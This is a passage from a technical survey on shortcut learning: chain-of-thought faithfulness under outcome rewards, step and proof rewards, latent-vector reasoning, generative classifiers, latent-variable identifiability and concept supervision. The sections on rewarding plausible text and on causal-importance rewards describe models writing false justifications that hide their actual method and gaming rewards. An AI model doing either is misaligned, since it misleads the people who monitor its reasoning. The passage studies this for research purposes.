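JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which here measures how much two yes-or-no distributions differ. The calculation uses tokens, which are words or parts of words. If the model gives its answer a probability of 0.95 at every cut, the score is 0, because the probability was already that high before the model wrote anything. If the probability is 0.1 for the first half of the chain and 0.95 for the second half, the score is about 0.22 with natural logarithms.

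The second measure, sufficiency of reasoning, tests whether another model can follow the chain. A verifier, GPT-4o mini, receives the chain with the final answer removed, once with the question and once without. The chain scores 1 if the verifier gives the same answer both times and 0 otherwise. The test is lenient because a chain can pass with steps missing.

They trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles and exercises with automatic answer checks. Outcome rewards improved accuracy, but causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. On 18 tasks, causal importance ended below 0.1. Scores that started low rarely recovered. Some chains shrank to a vague plan, such as one that restated the matrix operations to perform but gave no intermediate results. A Llama model trained on futoshiki, a number puzzle, ended up writing only "reasoning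 process here", the placeholder from its instructions.

To test whether the chains helped, they trained the same model to answer directly. On tasks where both measures ended below 0.15, direct answering was about 5 percentage points more accurate on average. On the other tasks, training with a chain was 18 points better. The tasks with low scores were therefore ones the model could learn without written reasoning, so an outcome reward gives it no incentive to keep a useful chain.

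Causal importance and sufficiency both rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. They also rose on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition questions, where accuracy went from 11% to 56%, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51, and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. Smaller models from the same family did worse on the puzzles. A larger one ended with higher sufficiency on more tasks, though some of its chains still had almost no causal importance.

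Yu and colleagues then tried two remedies. For eight of the worst tasks, they first trained the model to imitate chains written by a stronger model, o3-mini, without training it on the final answers. They then trained it using reinforcement learning with outcome rewards.

| Supervised chains | Final causal importance | Final sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | about 0.18 to 0.28 | about 0.45 to 0.5 |
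| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at around 30% without supervised chains and reached roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets of them. The model could evidently use such chains but was unlikely to discover them by itself.

The other remedy adds one of the two measures to the outcome reward. Rewarding either measure generally raised both, and accuracy stayed about the same. A model could raise its sufficiency by copying the question into the chain, but scores also improved on a stricter version that removes paraphrases of the question. The added rewards did not reliably help on tasks the model could initially hardly solve, because the rewards contain no information about how to solve a task.

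### How both papers can be right

Wen and colleagues measure whether a chain is correct, while causal importance measures one aspect of whether it is faithful. A model could reach an answer immediately and then write a correct derivation of it. The judge would accept that chain, but cutting it short would not change the answer. The chain about the rhombus is incorrect, but the model may well have needed it to reach 480. A verifier could also follow that chain's equations to 480, so the chain could score well on both of Yu and colleagues' measures.

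The experiments also differ in model size and subject matter, but both include difficult mathematics, where chains improved along with accuracy. This may be because these problems are too hard to solve without writing something down, whereas a small model can learn to rotate a matrix directly. Outcome rewards may therefore produce good chains when the task requires them, but the ReasoningGym results show that many tasks can be solved without them.

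### Rewards for individual steps

A step reward checks parts of the chain as well as, or instead of, the final answer. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026) compares a step reward with a final-answer reward by training a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on GSM8K. Its step reward is the share of the model's steps whose calculations match the reference solution, with a penalty for chains more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. This requires a worked solution for every training question, so here z is observed.

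They measured accuracy on the full test set. For 45 test questions, they also measured how many chains were logically well formed and how far the number of steps differed from the reference.

| Reward | Accuracy | Well-formed chains | Difference in number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps only | 63.7% | 22% | 6.5 |
| 90% steps, 10% answer | 61.1% | 60% | 3.5 |
| 50% steps, 50% answer | 57.4% | – | – |
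| 10% steps, 90% answer | 49.3% | – | – |
| Answer only | 53.8% | 40% | 3.6 |

Step rewards gave better answers. In one example, the problem was to find how much crepe paper James needs to go around a 20-by-15-foot room. The model trained on answers multiplied the two lengths, while the one trained on steps correctly added up the perimeter, 70 feet.

According to the paper's abstract, step rewards also produce more valid chains and lengths closer to the reference, but the paper's results show the opposite. The model trained only on steps wrote long chains that often contradicted themselves. This is understandable, because the reward compares numbers and ignores the argument that connects them. With 45 questions, the difference between 22% and 40% is only eight chains, which is weak evidence of harm, but the results show no sign of the claimed improvement. Adding a small reward for the answer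 produced the best chains.

A formal proof checker examines the connections too. *VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses one for questions that ask whether a statement is true, false or undecidable given some premises. The model argues for each possibility in a separate part of its response and writes formal proofs for "true" and "false", which the proof checker Lean 4 checks. The reward for the final answer applies to the whole response, and each part also has its own reward.

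Suppose the final answer is right but the proof for "true" is invalid. The answer might add an advantage of +1 to every word of the response, and the failed proof might add −0.5 to its own words. The proof's words then total +0.5, so training reinforces them less than the rest. If the penalty were larger than 1, the total would be negative, and training would suppress the bad proof despite the right answer, which an outcome reward alone cannot do.

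Chen and colleagues report average gains of 1.83% to 6.39% over the best competing methods for three models. Some of this gain may come from a repair stage, in which the model gets the checker's error messages and can revise a failed proof up to three times. Lean checks only that a proof follows from the formal premises, so it would not catch a mistake in translating the original text into those premises. Lean also has no proof to check in the part that argues for "undecidable".

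### Rewards for text that looks right

Most reasoning has neither a reference calculation nor a formal proof, so developers might use another language model to grade the text. This could reward chains of thought for being plausible. Suppose a model picks a multiple-choice option because of its position and says so in its chain. The grader would give that chain a low score. The model could earn a higher score by working out the answer properly, but it could also keep choosing by position and write a textbook justification. The grader cannot distinguish these methods if they give the same answer, and writing a false justification may be easier to learn. The model would then still choose by position, but people reading the chain would no longer see that.

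OpenAI states in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that its automated graders do not see the chain of thought during reinforcement learning. This removes a direct incentive to write reasoning that a grader would score highly, but it does not make the chain faithful. In the ReasoningGym experiments, no grader read the chains during standard training, and many chains still lost their influence on the answer.

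The added reward for causal importance is less exposed to this problem because it depends on how the chain affects the model's own answer, not on how the text looks. But a model might exploit this reward by keeping its answer improbable until the last few words of the chain, whatever the earlier words say. Yu and colleagues found more concrete steps and explicit calculations in chains trained with this reward, so their models apparently did more than that.

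### Reasoning in hidden vectors

Some models do their intermediate reasoning without words. In COCONUT, the model feeds its last hidden state, a vector, back in as the next input instead of choosing a word. Training starts with written steps and replaces them with vectors one at a time. This can make reasoning more compact, but nobody can read the steps, so researchers have to test them by changing the vectors and observing how the answer changes.

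Jin, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, tracked such models throughout training. In their main task, the model is given a network of links described in words and must choose which of two candidates can be reached from a starting point. They changed the links in 405 questions so that the other candidate became correct. A model that follows the links should change its answer.

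With GPT-2, a small language model, accuracy on the original questions rose from 72.8% to 90.6% as vectors replaced the second and third written steps. But among the questions it answered correctly, the share on which it changed its answer after the edit fell from 69.5% to 28.3%. In the version with the best validation accuracy, this share was 16.6%, compared with 72.5% for a model that wrote out its reasoning. Late in training, the model was still 96.8% accurate after edits that left the answer unchanged, so the edits had not simply confused it.

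Replacing the vectors with random noise also had less effect on the answers to these questions as training went on. On GSM8K, the effect of noise also shrank when the model chose between two answers, but it grew when the model had to produce the number itself, so hidden steps do sometimes affect the answer. Jin and colleagues found that delaying the switch to vectors also delayed the loss of responsiveness, and that supervising the vectors with the written steps they had replaced made the model more responsive in the later stages of training.

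## Modelling how the inputs arise, not only the labels

A model that only learns to predict labels can ignore any part of the input that does not help it. A generative classifier learns in the opposite direction. For each label y it learns p(x | y), a distribution over the inputs that carry that label, and then classifies with Bayes' rule:

p(y | x) = p(x | y) · p(y) / Σ_y′ p(x | y′) · p(y′)

Researchers call the usual kind of classifier, which learns p(y | x) directly, discriminative.

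### A lung shadow and a metal token

The X-ray classifier in the first section used a metal token to recognise the hospital. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the training scans show pneumonia. Of the scans with pneumonia, 95% show a shadow on the lung and 90% show a token. Of the others, 5% show a shadow and 10% show a token. Among scans with the same label, the two features are independent.

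| Scan | p(x given pneumonia) | p(x given healthy) | Pneumonia, by Bayes' rule | Pneumonia, from the token alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow and token | 0.855 | 0.005 | 99% | 90% |
| Shadow only | 0.095 | 0.045 | 68% | 10% |
| Token only | 0.045 | 0.095 | 32% | 90% |
| Neither | 0.005 | 0.855 | 1% | 10% |

A discriminative classifier that uses only the token is right on 90% of the training scans. At a new hospital that leaves tokens on half its scans, whatever the diagnosis, this classifier would be right half the time. The generative classifier would still be right 95% of the time.

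With enough data, a discriminative classifier would also learn to use the shadow, and would then give the same probabilities as Bayes' rule. But the training signal for doing so is weaker. If the loss is the negative log-probability, learning how shadows relate to pneumonia lowers the generative model's loss by 0.49 per scan, however reliable the token is. For a discriminative model that already uses the token, the reduction is only 0.21, and it falls to zero if the token matches every training label.

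The generative classifier accounts for both features but may give one more weight than the other. If the token appeared on 99% of the scans with pneumonia and 1% of the others, a scan with a token and no shadow would have an 84% probability of pneumonia, so the generative classifier would also predict pneumonia because of the token.

### Diffusion models and language models as classifiers

Early results with image generators hinted that this approach might avoid some shortcuts. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, turned text-to-image models into classifiers and found that one, Imagen, had a shape bias of 99%, which was a record and close to that of people. However, such models are trained on huge amounts of extra data, which could also explain the result.

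Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) therefore trained both kinds of classifier from scratch on the same data in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*. Their generative classifiers for images were diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. To classify a photograph, the algorithm adds random noise to it, and the network estimates that noise once for each possible label. The algorithm picks the label with the smallest average error, because a small error roughly corresponds to a high p(x | y).

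The text model is autoregressive, meaning it predicts each word from the words before it. Every training comment starts with a token for its label. At test time, the algorithm puts each possible label's token in front of the comment and picks the label that makes the whole comment most probable.

They tested five data sets:

- Waterbirds has photographs of birds whose background, water or land, usually matches the kind of bird.
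- CelebA has photographs of faces, and the task is to recognise blond hair. Very few of the blond people are men.
- Camelyon has tissue samples from three hospitals for training and from a fourth for testing.
- FMoW has satellite images, with a test set from a different period and with regional differences.
- CivilComments has online comments, and the task is to recognise toxic ones without relying on which demographic group they mention.

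The shifted accuracy in the table is measured on the new hospital for Camelyon and on the worst-scoring group for the other data sets. The "best remedy" is the best of three discriminative methods meant to counter shortcuts.

| Data set | Familiar data, ordinary | Familiar data, generative | Shifted, ordinary | Shifted, best remedy | Shifted, generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8 | 96.8 | 32.2 | 32.9 | 79.4 |
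| CelebA | 92.4 | 91.2 | 50.5 | 68.9 | 69.4 |
| Camelyon | 95.2 | 98.3 | 78.3 | 78.3 | 90.8 |
| FMoW | 51.1 | 62.8 | 27.5 | 31.8 | 35.8 |
| CivilComments | 90.6 | 79.8 | 53.3 | 58.1 | 61.4 |

The generative classifier did best on all five shifted tests, although on CelebA it beat the best remedy by only half a point. On CivilComments it lost more than 10 points on familiar data.

Li and colleagues attribute the gains to a training signal that persists throughout training. A discriminative model can use a shortcut to fit most examples confidently, after which those examples contribute almost nothing to its gradient. On CivilComments, the gradient from the majority group soon vanished for the discriminative model but rose slightly for the generative one.

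They also tested other explanations. Larger discriminative image networks did no better. A language model trained on CivilComments to predict the label had a worst-group accuracy of 35.7%. Training it to predict the comment's words as well gave 35.4%, while training it to predict the words given the label gave 61.4%. So modelling the inputs helped only when the label was part of that model.

### When the advantage disappears

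To find out when the generative approach works better, Li and colleagues built an artificial task with labels of +1 and −1. A core feature equals the label plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.15, a spurious feature matches the label 90% of the time, and 1,024 other features are pure noise. They compared logistic regression, a simple discriminative method, with linear discriminant analysis, which fits a bell-shaped distribution to each class.

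The two methods did about equally well on familiar data. But the generative method gave the spurious feature almost no weight after as few as 16 examples, while logistic regression relied on that feature until it was trained on thousands. Logistic regression did better on both familiar and shifted data when the noise in the core feature was raised to 0.6, a level at which the core feature alone gives the wrong label about 5% of the time. It also did better on both when the pure-noise features varied little.

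An independent test found the advantage on some real data sets but not on others. In *Revisiting Autoregressive Models for Generative Image Classification*, Sudakov, Babenko and Baranchuk (2026) trained transformer-based ordinary and diffusion classifiers in two sizes. They also trained a generative classifier that cuts an image into 256 pieces, predicts them one at a time, and averages its scores over 20 random orders of the pieces. The table gives accuracy on the shifted tests, with the smaller model first.

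| Data set | Ordinary | Diffusion | Random-order |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 34.2, 35.9 | 60.1, 59.6 | 60.0, 63.9 |
| FMoW | 13.7, 14.0 | 28.1, 27.4 | 27.6, 27.3 |
| Camelyon | 58.1, 53.8 | 58.6, 52.5 | 78.3, 76.3 |

Results on Camelyon seem to depend heavily on the particular model. At the new hospital, the diffusion model was no better than the ordinary one. The random-order model was much better, but its larger version scored only 50.1 with a fixed order. Li and colleagues also found their Camelyon results noisy, and a smaller generative model did significantly better than one 5.5 times its size.

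Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026) object most directly in *Generative vs Discriminative?*, arguing that the artificial comparison favoured linear discriminant analysis because the method has an exact solution and assumes the kind of distribution that the data have. They ran a similar task with two small neural networks (17,410 and 18,440 parameters) trained in the same way, and this time the generative network had the lower worst-group accuracy. It also fell to near chance as they added noise features, so its errors may partly reflect a poor model of the inputs rather than reliance on the shortcut.

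They then rewrote film reviews so that most positive ones used Gen Z slang and most negative ones used Shakespearean English. When style matched sentiment in 90% of reviews, worst-group accuracy was about 27% for BERT, a discriminative language model, and near zero for a generative classifier based on GPT-2. The two models also differ in architecture and pre-training.

The result was also reversed on CivilComments, the data set that Li and colleagues used. Among the largest models trained from scratch, BERT had a worst-group accuracy of 42.2% and the generative classifier had 36.7%. The smallest generative model scored 0%, but this is weak evidence of a demographic shortcut, because its overall accuracy of 88.6% and F1 score of 0.833 match those of a model that labels every comment harmless.

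Some of the disagreement may come from how the researchers selected their models. Li and colleagues used accuracy averaged equally over toxic and harmless comments, while Kasa and colleagues used a score weighted by class size, which favours the far more common harmless comments. Their results also differ on putting the label at the end of the text, so that the model learns to predict the words and then the label. This made no difference for Li and colleagues, but two models that Kasa and colleagues trained this way had worst-group accuracies of 52.9% and 54.0%, about 10 points above BERT models of the same size.

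So a generative objective can reduce reliance on a shortcut, but not reliably. The results on faces and satellite images have held up in a second set of experiments, but the evidence on text conflicts.

### The cost of scoring every label

A discriminative classifier runs its network once per image. On the data sets with two labels, Li and colleagues used 100 noise samples for each label, so their generative classifier ran a network with 395 million parameters 200 times per image. They describe the computation needed to use generative classifiers as impractically high, although training one took only about three days on a single graphics processor.

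The amount of computation grows with the number of labels. ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, has 1,000 labels, so a diffusion classifier with 250 runs per label needs 250,000 runs to classify one photograph. The random-order classifier needs 20,000. Sudakov and colleagues found that it was more accurate than the diffusion classifier and up to 25 times faster.

Generative text classifiers are also sensitive to rounding, because they add up a score for every word. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) reports that compressing trained classifiers and moving them from a graphics processor to an ordinary one changed about 0.3% of BERT's labels and an average of 5.6% of a generative GPT-2 classifier's labels.

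### Inferring the labels that are missing

Modelling the inputs also makes it possible to learn from examples with no label at all. In a semi-supervised generative model, some examples have values for the latent variable z or the label y, and training sums over whatever is missing. If z produces both the input and the label, each example contributes one of these terms:

| Recorded in the data | Term in the objective |
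|---|---|
| x, z and y | log [p(z) · p(x given z) · p(y given z)] |
| x and y | log Σ_z p(z) · p(x given z) · p(y given z) |
| x and z | log [p(z) · p(x given z)] |
| x only | log Σ_z p(z) · p(x given z) |

Expectation-maximisation works here too, but it keeps the recorded values of z fixed.

Suppose a clinic wants to distinguish two kinds of growth, A and B, by their width. A doctor has identified one A, 10 mm wide, and one B, 20 mm wide. With only these two examples, the natural boundary is halfway between them, at 15 mm. But suppose the clinic also has hundreds of unlabelled growths, which form two groups with equal numbers and equal spread, centred on 10 mm and 16 mm. The labelled examples identify the first group as A and the second as B, so the boundary moves to 13 mm, halfway between the centres, and a 14 mm growth counts as B instead of A.

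This only works if the groups in the inputs correspond to z. If the clinic has two scanners and one magnifies the image, the two groups might correspond to the scanners instead.

### When the inputs drown out the labels

A model that fits the inputs well can be useless for predicting the label. *Prediction-Constrained Training for Semi-Supervised Mixture and Topic Models* (Hughes, Weiner and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a model that sorts medical records by topic. It may find topics such as diabetes and heart disease, which are common but don't help a doctor predict how well a sleep therapy will work.

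Adding the labels to the model barely changes this, because

log p(x, y) = log p(x) + log p(y | x)

and the first term is usually far larger. Suppose a record has 500 words and the model's loss is 7 per word, or 3,500 in total. Guessing a yes-or-no label at random costs 0.69. Reducing the loss on the words by 0.02% is then worth as much as predicting the label perfectly.

A common workaround is to count each label as if it appeared many times in the record. Hughes and colleagues show why this can fail, using six points at the integers 1 to 6. The points at 2, 4 and 5 are positive and the others negative, and the model must fit them with two bell-shaped clusters. With many copies of each label, the best solution puts all the positive points in one cluster and all the negative ones in the other. These clusters overlap so much that the model misclassifies the points at 2 and 3 when given only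 their positions.

A better solution uses a narrow cluster around 4 and 5 and a broad one for everything else. It misclassifies only the point at 2, and the log-probability of the labels rises from −3.51 to −2.66. Copying the labels doesn't lead to this solution because training uses each point's label to assign it to a cluster, while at test time the model has to assign it without the label.

Prediction-constrained training puts the requirement on the prediction itself. It looks for the best model of the inputs among those that predict the labels well enough:

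minimise −Σ log p(x) subject to −Σ log p(y | x) ≤ L

In p(y | x), the model infers z from the input alone, just as it must at test time. In practice, training minimises

−Σ log p(x) − λ Σ log p(y | x)

where a larger λ corresponds to a stricter limit L. At λ = 1 this is the ordinary joint likelihood, and as λ grows the model increasingly resembles a discriminative one. Unlabelled records contribute only to the first sum, so λ has to grow as labels become rarer. If only 1% of the records have labels, it takes a λ roughly 100 times as large to keep the same balance.

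The constraint makes z useful for predicting the label. It does not ensure that z is the quantity that produced the data.

### Rotating the hidden variables

Even a perfect model of the inputs can have the wrong latent variables. Suppose each picture shows a disc whose size z₁ and brightness z₂ are independent and follow the standard bell curve, with mean 0 and variance 1. Define two new variables:

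u = (z₁ + z₂) / √2 and v = (z₁ − z₂) / √2

The joint density of z₁ and z₂ depends only on z₁² + z₂², the squared distance from the centre. The new variables, u and v, are a 45-degree rotation of the old ones (with one axis flipped), which leaves that distance unchanged, so they are also independent and follow the same bell curve. A second model can use u and v as its latent variables, convert them back to size and brightness, and generate the same pictures with the same probabilities, so the two models cannot be distinguished by collecting more pictures.

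The second model's variables have no simple meaning. A disc with size 1 and brightness 1 has u = 1.41 and v = 0. If its size increases to 2 and its brightness stays the same, u becomes 2.12 and v becomes 0.71.

Other distributions sometimes rule out such a rotation. An earlier section described a label that depends on 3a + b and a model that replaces a and b with their sum and difference. Suppose a and b are independent and uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. If the sum is close to 2, both must be close to 1, so the difference must be close to 0. The sum and difference are therefore not independent, and a model that requires independent latent variables cannot use them in place of a and b. Linear independent component analysis uses this idea and can recover non-Gaussian variables when the inputs are linear mixtures of them.

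It does not extend to networks that can compute any function. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues prove in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) that for any vector z of two or more independent latent variables with a density, there are infinitely many invertible functions f such that f(z) has the same distribution as z but every new variable depends on every old one. One such function transforms each variable to follow a standard normal distribution, rotates the result, and then reverses the transformation.

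The theorem covers arbitrary data, but real data might have structure that helps. So Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven image data sets, using six methods designed to give each factor, such as size, its own variable. The random starting point and the training settings mattered more than the choice of method. The researchers also found no reliable way to pick the good models without knowing the true factors.

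### Information that rules out the rotation

The two disc models can be separated with a little more information than the pictures themselves.

One source is paired examples, such as pictures of the same disc before and after a change in either its size or its brightness, but not both. In the first model, one variable changes in each pair, while in the rotated model both change, as they did when the size went from 1 to 2. Requiring that only one variable change therefore excludes the rotated model, even if nobody records which factor changed. Locatello and colleagues note that successive video frames have known relations of this kind.

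Data from several environments can do the same. Suppose brightness has a variance of 4 instead of 1 in pictures taken at night, while everything else stays the same. The covariance of u and v is half the difference between the variances of z₁ and z₂. It is 0 by day but (1 − 4) / 2 = −1.5 at night, so u and v are no longer independent. A model that requires independent variables in both environments therefore rules out the rotation.

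An auxiliary label, such as the time each picture was taken, can define such groups. The spread of the factors must differ between the groups, not just their averages. If the discs were only brighter on average at night, the averages of u and v would differ between day and night, but u and v would remain independent.

These arguments exclude rotations, but a flexible network can also distort the variables in other ways. Excluding those distortions generally requires more groups or more kinds of pairs, and even then the order, sign and scale of the variables remain undetermined.

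### The same data with different effects

A model can have the right latent variables, with the right names, and still be wrong about what causes what. Suppose a survey records whether people sleep badly (x), whether they are depressed (z) and whether they miss work (y). Here are two models, with invented numbers:

- In the first, depression causes both bad sleep and absence. Half the people are depressed. Of these, 80% sleep badly and 60% miss work, compared with 20% and 10% of the others.
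- In the second, bad sleep causes depression, which causes absence. Half the people sleep badly. Of these, 80% become depressed, compared with 20% of those who sleep well. Depression leads to absence at the same rates as in the first model.

Both models give every combination of x, z and y the same probability. For example, the probability that someone sleeps badly, is depressed and misses work is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.24 in both. Both also predict that a bad sleeper has a 50% chance of missing work and a good sleeper has a 20% chance.

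Now suppose a treatment makes everyone sleep well.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| People who miss work before the treatment | 35% | 35% |
| People who miss work after the treatment | 35% | 20% |

In the first model, sleep problems are only a symptom, so treating them changes nothing else. In the second, treating them means fewer people become depressed and fewer miss work.

Recording everyone's depression would not show which model is right, since the models already match on z. Locatello and colleagues make the same point about inputs in general, that infinitely many generative models fit any distribution, so the data alone cannot identify the causal one. The direction of a formula doesn't identify it either. The product rule allows any joint distribution to be written as p(x | y) · p(y), so a generative classifier can compute this product even if the label does not produce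 the input. To tell the two models apart, researchers could improve the sleep of a random half of the people and compare how often each half misses work.

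## Supervising a small part of the reason

If the labels allow several readings of the hidden step, identifying the right one requires information from another source. A wrong reading remains possible if the extractor can learn it, the inference rule maps it to the right label for every training example, and the loss doesn't penalise it. A remedy can therefore add data about z, extend the rule, restrict the functions the extractor can learn, or change the loss.

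### Labelling exclusive-or

In exclusive-or, an extractor that sees both bits at once has 16 remappings that fit the labels, because each of the four bit pairs has two acceptable readings. If an annotator labels every picture of 01 as 01, that pair has only one reading left and the other three still have two each, so 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 remappings remain. Each further labelled pair halves the number again, so all four pairs must be labelled to rule out every remapping except the correct one.

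If one shared function reads each bit separately, only the true reading and the flip fit. A single labelled bit rules out the flip.

The table gives the number of remappings left after several additions. The second task is to decide whether both bits are 1. With reconstruction, the model must redraw the input from its concepts, so it can't give two different bit pairs the same reading.

| Added to the exclusive-or labels | Extractor sees both bits | One shared function per bit |
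|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 | 2 |
| Labels for one bit pair, 01 | 8 | 1 |
| Labels for all four bit pairs | 1 | 1 |
| A second task | 4 | 1 |
| Reconstruction | 4 | 2 |
| Reconstruction and labels for 01 | 2 | 1 |
| Reconstruction and labels for 01 and 00 | 1 | 1 |

Reconstruction halves the number of pairs that need labels. Once 01 is read correctly, 10 can't share that reading and has to take the other one. But reconstruction doesn't prevent the flip, because a decoder can learn to draw a 1 from the concept "0".

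For an unrestricted extractor, the number of concept labels needed grows with the number of concept combinations, which runs into the millions for the driving scenes. Marconato and colleagues warn in their 2026 overview that a flexible extractor could fit every labelled combination and still get the others wrong. This is a worst case, since real networks usually carry over some of what they learn to new combinations. Processing each object separately makes that transfer much more reliable, but it requires separating the objects first. In street scenes, this takes hand-drawn boxes or an object detector, which makes its own mistakes.

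### Choosing a second task

A second task can replace concept labels if it uses the same concepts, as in the earlier experiment with sums and products. Some second tasks help less, as the two training examples from the first section show. In one, a 4 and a 5 have the sum 9, and in the other, a 3 and a 2 have the sum 5.

| Labels for the two examples | Readings of the four digits that fit |
|---|---|
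| Sum | 60 |
| Sum, and whether the first digit is larger | 15 |
| Sum and product | 4 |
| Sum, product, and whether the first digit is larger | 1 |

A classifier that calls every 4 a 5 and every 5 a 4 still gets a sum of 9 and a product of 20. The same swap works for 2 and 3, so the sum and product leave four readings of these examples. Marconato and colleagues state that only the true reading is left, which isn't quite right. Asking which digit is larger rules out the swaps.

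A second task requires a second label for each example, though these labels may be easier to collect than concept labels. A bigger difficulty is finding a task that removes the remaining shortcuts. The overview lists this as an open problem.

### Adding knowledge to the rule

Another way to remove shortcuts is to state more facts about the concepts. Suppose the driving model also has the rule that red and green lights are never on together. An extractor that swaps red lights and pedestrians now breaks this rule on a picture of a pedestrian and a green light, because it outputs both lights. This method needs no new labels, but the training data must include such pictures. It also needs another true fact to state, and the rules of addition can't be changed to make addition less ambiguous.

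A strict rule does damage if it is wrong even occasionally. At a junction where the camera sees two sets of lights, red and green can appear together, and the model would have to misread one of them. Song and Hoehndorf (2026), in *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, therefore make such rules soft. An ontology is a set of formal statements about how concepts relate. Each combination of concepts z gets a weight

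w(z) = exp(−β × total penalty of the statements that z violates)

where β sets the strength of the prior. Training then maximises

log [Σ_{z that gives y} p(z | x) · w(z) / Σ_z p(z | x) · w(z)]

Suppose the label is the sum 9, the extractor considers (4, 5) and (5, 4) equally likely, and a soft rule puts the smaller digit first. With β = 1 and a penalty of 1 for breaking the rule, (4, 5) has weight 1 and (5, 4) has weight 0.37. If these are the only candidates, their posterior probabilities are 73% and 27%.

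This preference disappears once the extractor is certain. If it gives (5, 4) a probability of 1, the sums above and below the line are both 0.37, and the objective reaches its maximum of zero, as it does for (4, 5). As Song and Hoehndorf acknowledge, the soft prior can steer training towards the right solution, but it doesn't make the wrong one any less optimal.

Their clearest result is on digit addition, where they used a rule that puts the smaller digit first. They scored the concepts twice, once using the network's direct digit predictions and once using structured decoding, which picks the most probable pair of digits given the network's output, the predicted sum and the prior.

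| Method | F1, network alone | F1, structured decoding |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.215 | 0.222 |
| The same prior as strict rules | 0.267 | 0.257 |
| Soft prior | 0.498 | 0.915 |
| Full concept labels | 0.991 | 0.933 |

In a diagnostic over ten training runs, structured decoding scored above 0.85 in nine runs with the soft prior and in none with the comparison methods. The network's own score was 0.498. The higher scores do not show that the network learned to read digits, because the decoder also had the predicted sum and the order of the digits, which together leave at most five possible pairs. Song and Hoehndorf acknowledge this and use the lower score in their main results.

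The ordering rule is also specific to this data set rather than general knowledge about digits. The researchers built the data set by putting the smaller digit first and then gave the model that fact. Without the rule, the network's score fell to 0.260. As an earlier section explained, labels alone should have been enough for a classifier that reads each picture separately. The low scores without the prior therefore suggest that this network could mix the two pictures or that training went wrong.

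On driving scenes with six concepts, the soft prior raised the score only slightly, from 0.332 to 0.362, while full concept labels reached 0.456. Song and Hoehndorf kept an expert rule for the prior only if fewer than 5% of the real concept labels violated it, so choosing the rules required concept labels even though training didn't.

The case for soft rules over strict ones is stronger. In a task with three binary digits, 20% of the training examples violated the supplied rules. The strict version scored 0.520 on the concepts and the soft version scored 0.780. But DeepProbLog scored 0.775 without the rules, so the soft rules did no harm here but did not clearly help. Soft rules can still mislead the decoder. When Song and Hoehndorf deliberately added a rule that favoured a shortcut, the decoder moved towards that shortcut as the rule's weight increased.

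### Changing the loss

Reconstruction and entropy terms need no concept labels. An entropy term, like the one in the section on concept bottlenecks, rewards even use of the concept values. Both terms discourage merging, where the model gives several true concepts the same value.

Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, tested these terms on the first section's task with 16 digit pairs. They also tried labelling every 4 and every 9 in the training set. The table gives F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1, for the digits.

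| Added to the sum labels | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Reconstruction | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Entropy | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| Labels for every 4 and 9 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Entropy and labels | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.98 |
| Reconstruction, entropy and labels | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.95 |
| Prototypes, one labelled picture per digit | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

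With DeepProbLog, the entropy term and concept labels each failed alone, but together they almost solved the task. This fits the counts for exclusive-or, where ruling out merged readings made each label more informative. With labels alone, DeepProbLog used only three of the ten digit values, and adding the entropy term made it use nearly all of them. The Semantic Loss improved much less from the same additions, so success also depends on how the system combines the network with the rule.

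These losses have limits that more data won't remove. Any even use of the values satisfies an entropy term, even if the values are shuffled. Reconstruction needs a second network to redraw the input, which is practical for a digit but difficult for a pedestrian in a busy street. Contrastive learning is easier to train. It pushes altered copies of a picture towards the same concepts and different pictures towards different ones, but the alterations must preserve the meaning, which rules out turning a 6 upside down because it becomes a 9.

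Smoothing prevents confident wrong readings by keeping the model from becoming certain about any combination, but the model can still split its probability equally between two wrong combinations that give the right label. Smoothing also conflicts with concept labels and reconstruction, which both push the model towards definite concepts.

### One labelled example per concept

The last row of the table uses prototypes, which get more out of a concept label by applying it to every input that looks similar. A network turns each picture into a vector, called an embedding. The prototype for "4" is the average embedding of the labelled 4s, or just one embedding if there is only one labelled picture. The probability that a new picture x shows concept c is

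p(c | x) = exp(−‖f(x) − m_c‖²) / Σ_c′ exp(−‖f(x) − m_c′‖²)

where f(x) is the picture's embedding and m_c is the prototype of concept c. If the squared distances to the prototypes of 4, 9 and 7 are 1, 2 and 4, and these are the only options, the probabilities are 71%, 26% and 4%.

Training still uses the sum labels and the addition rule, and it gives the most credit to whichever acceptable reading was already most probable (see the section on training). Prototypes make a reading more probable if the picture resembles the labelled example, so the credit tends to go to the correct reading.

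Andolfi and Giunchiglia prove how the update changes. In their example, a picture of a dog lies close to the prototype for "dog". The update's strength is about 2.0 for "dog", 0.3 for "cat", 0.25 for "duck" and 0.0005 for "shark". With an ordinary network and the same loss, the strength is about 1.0 for all four, so the update doesn't depend on what the picture looks like.

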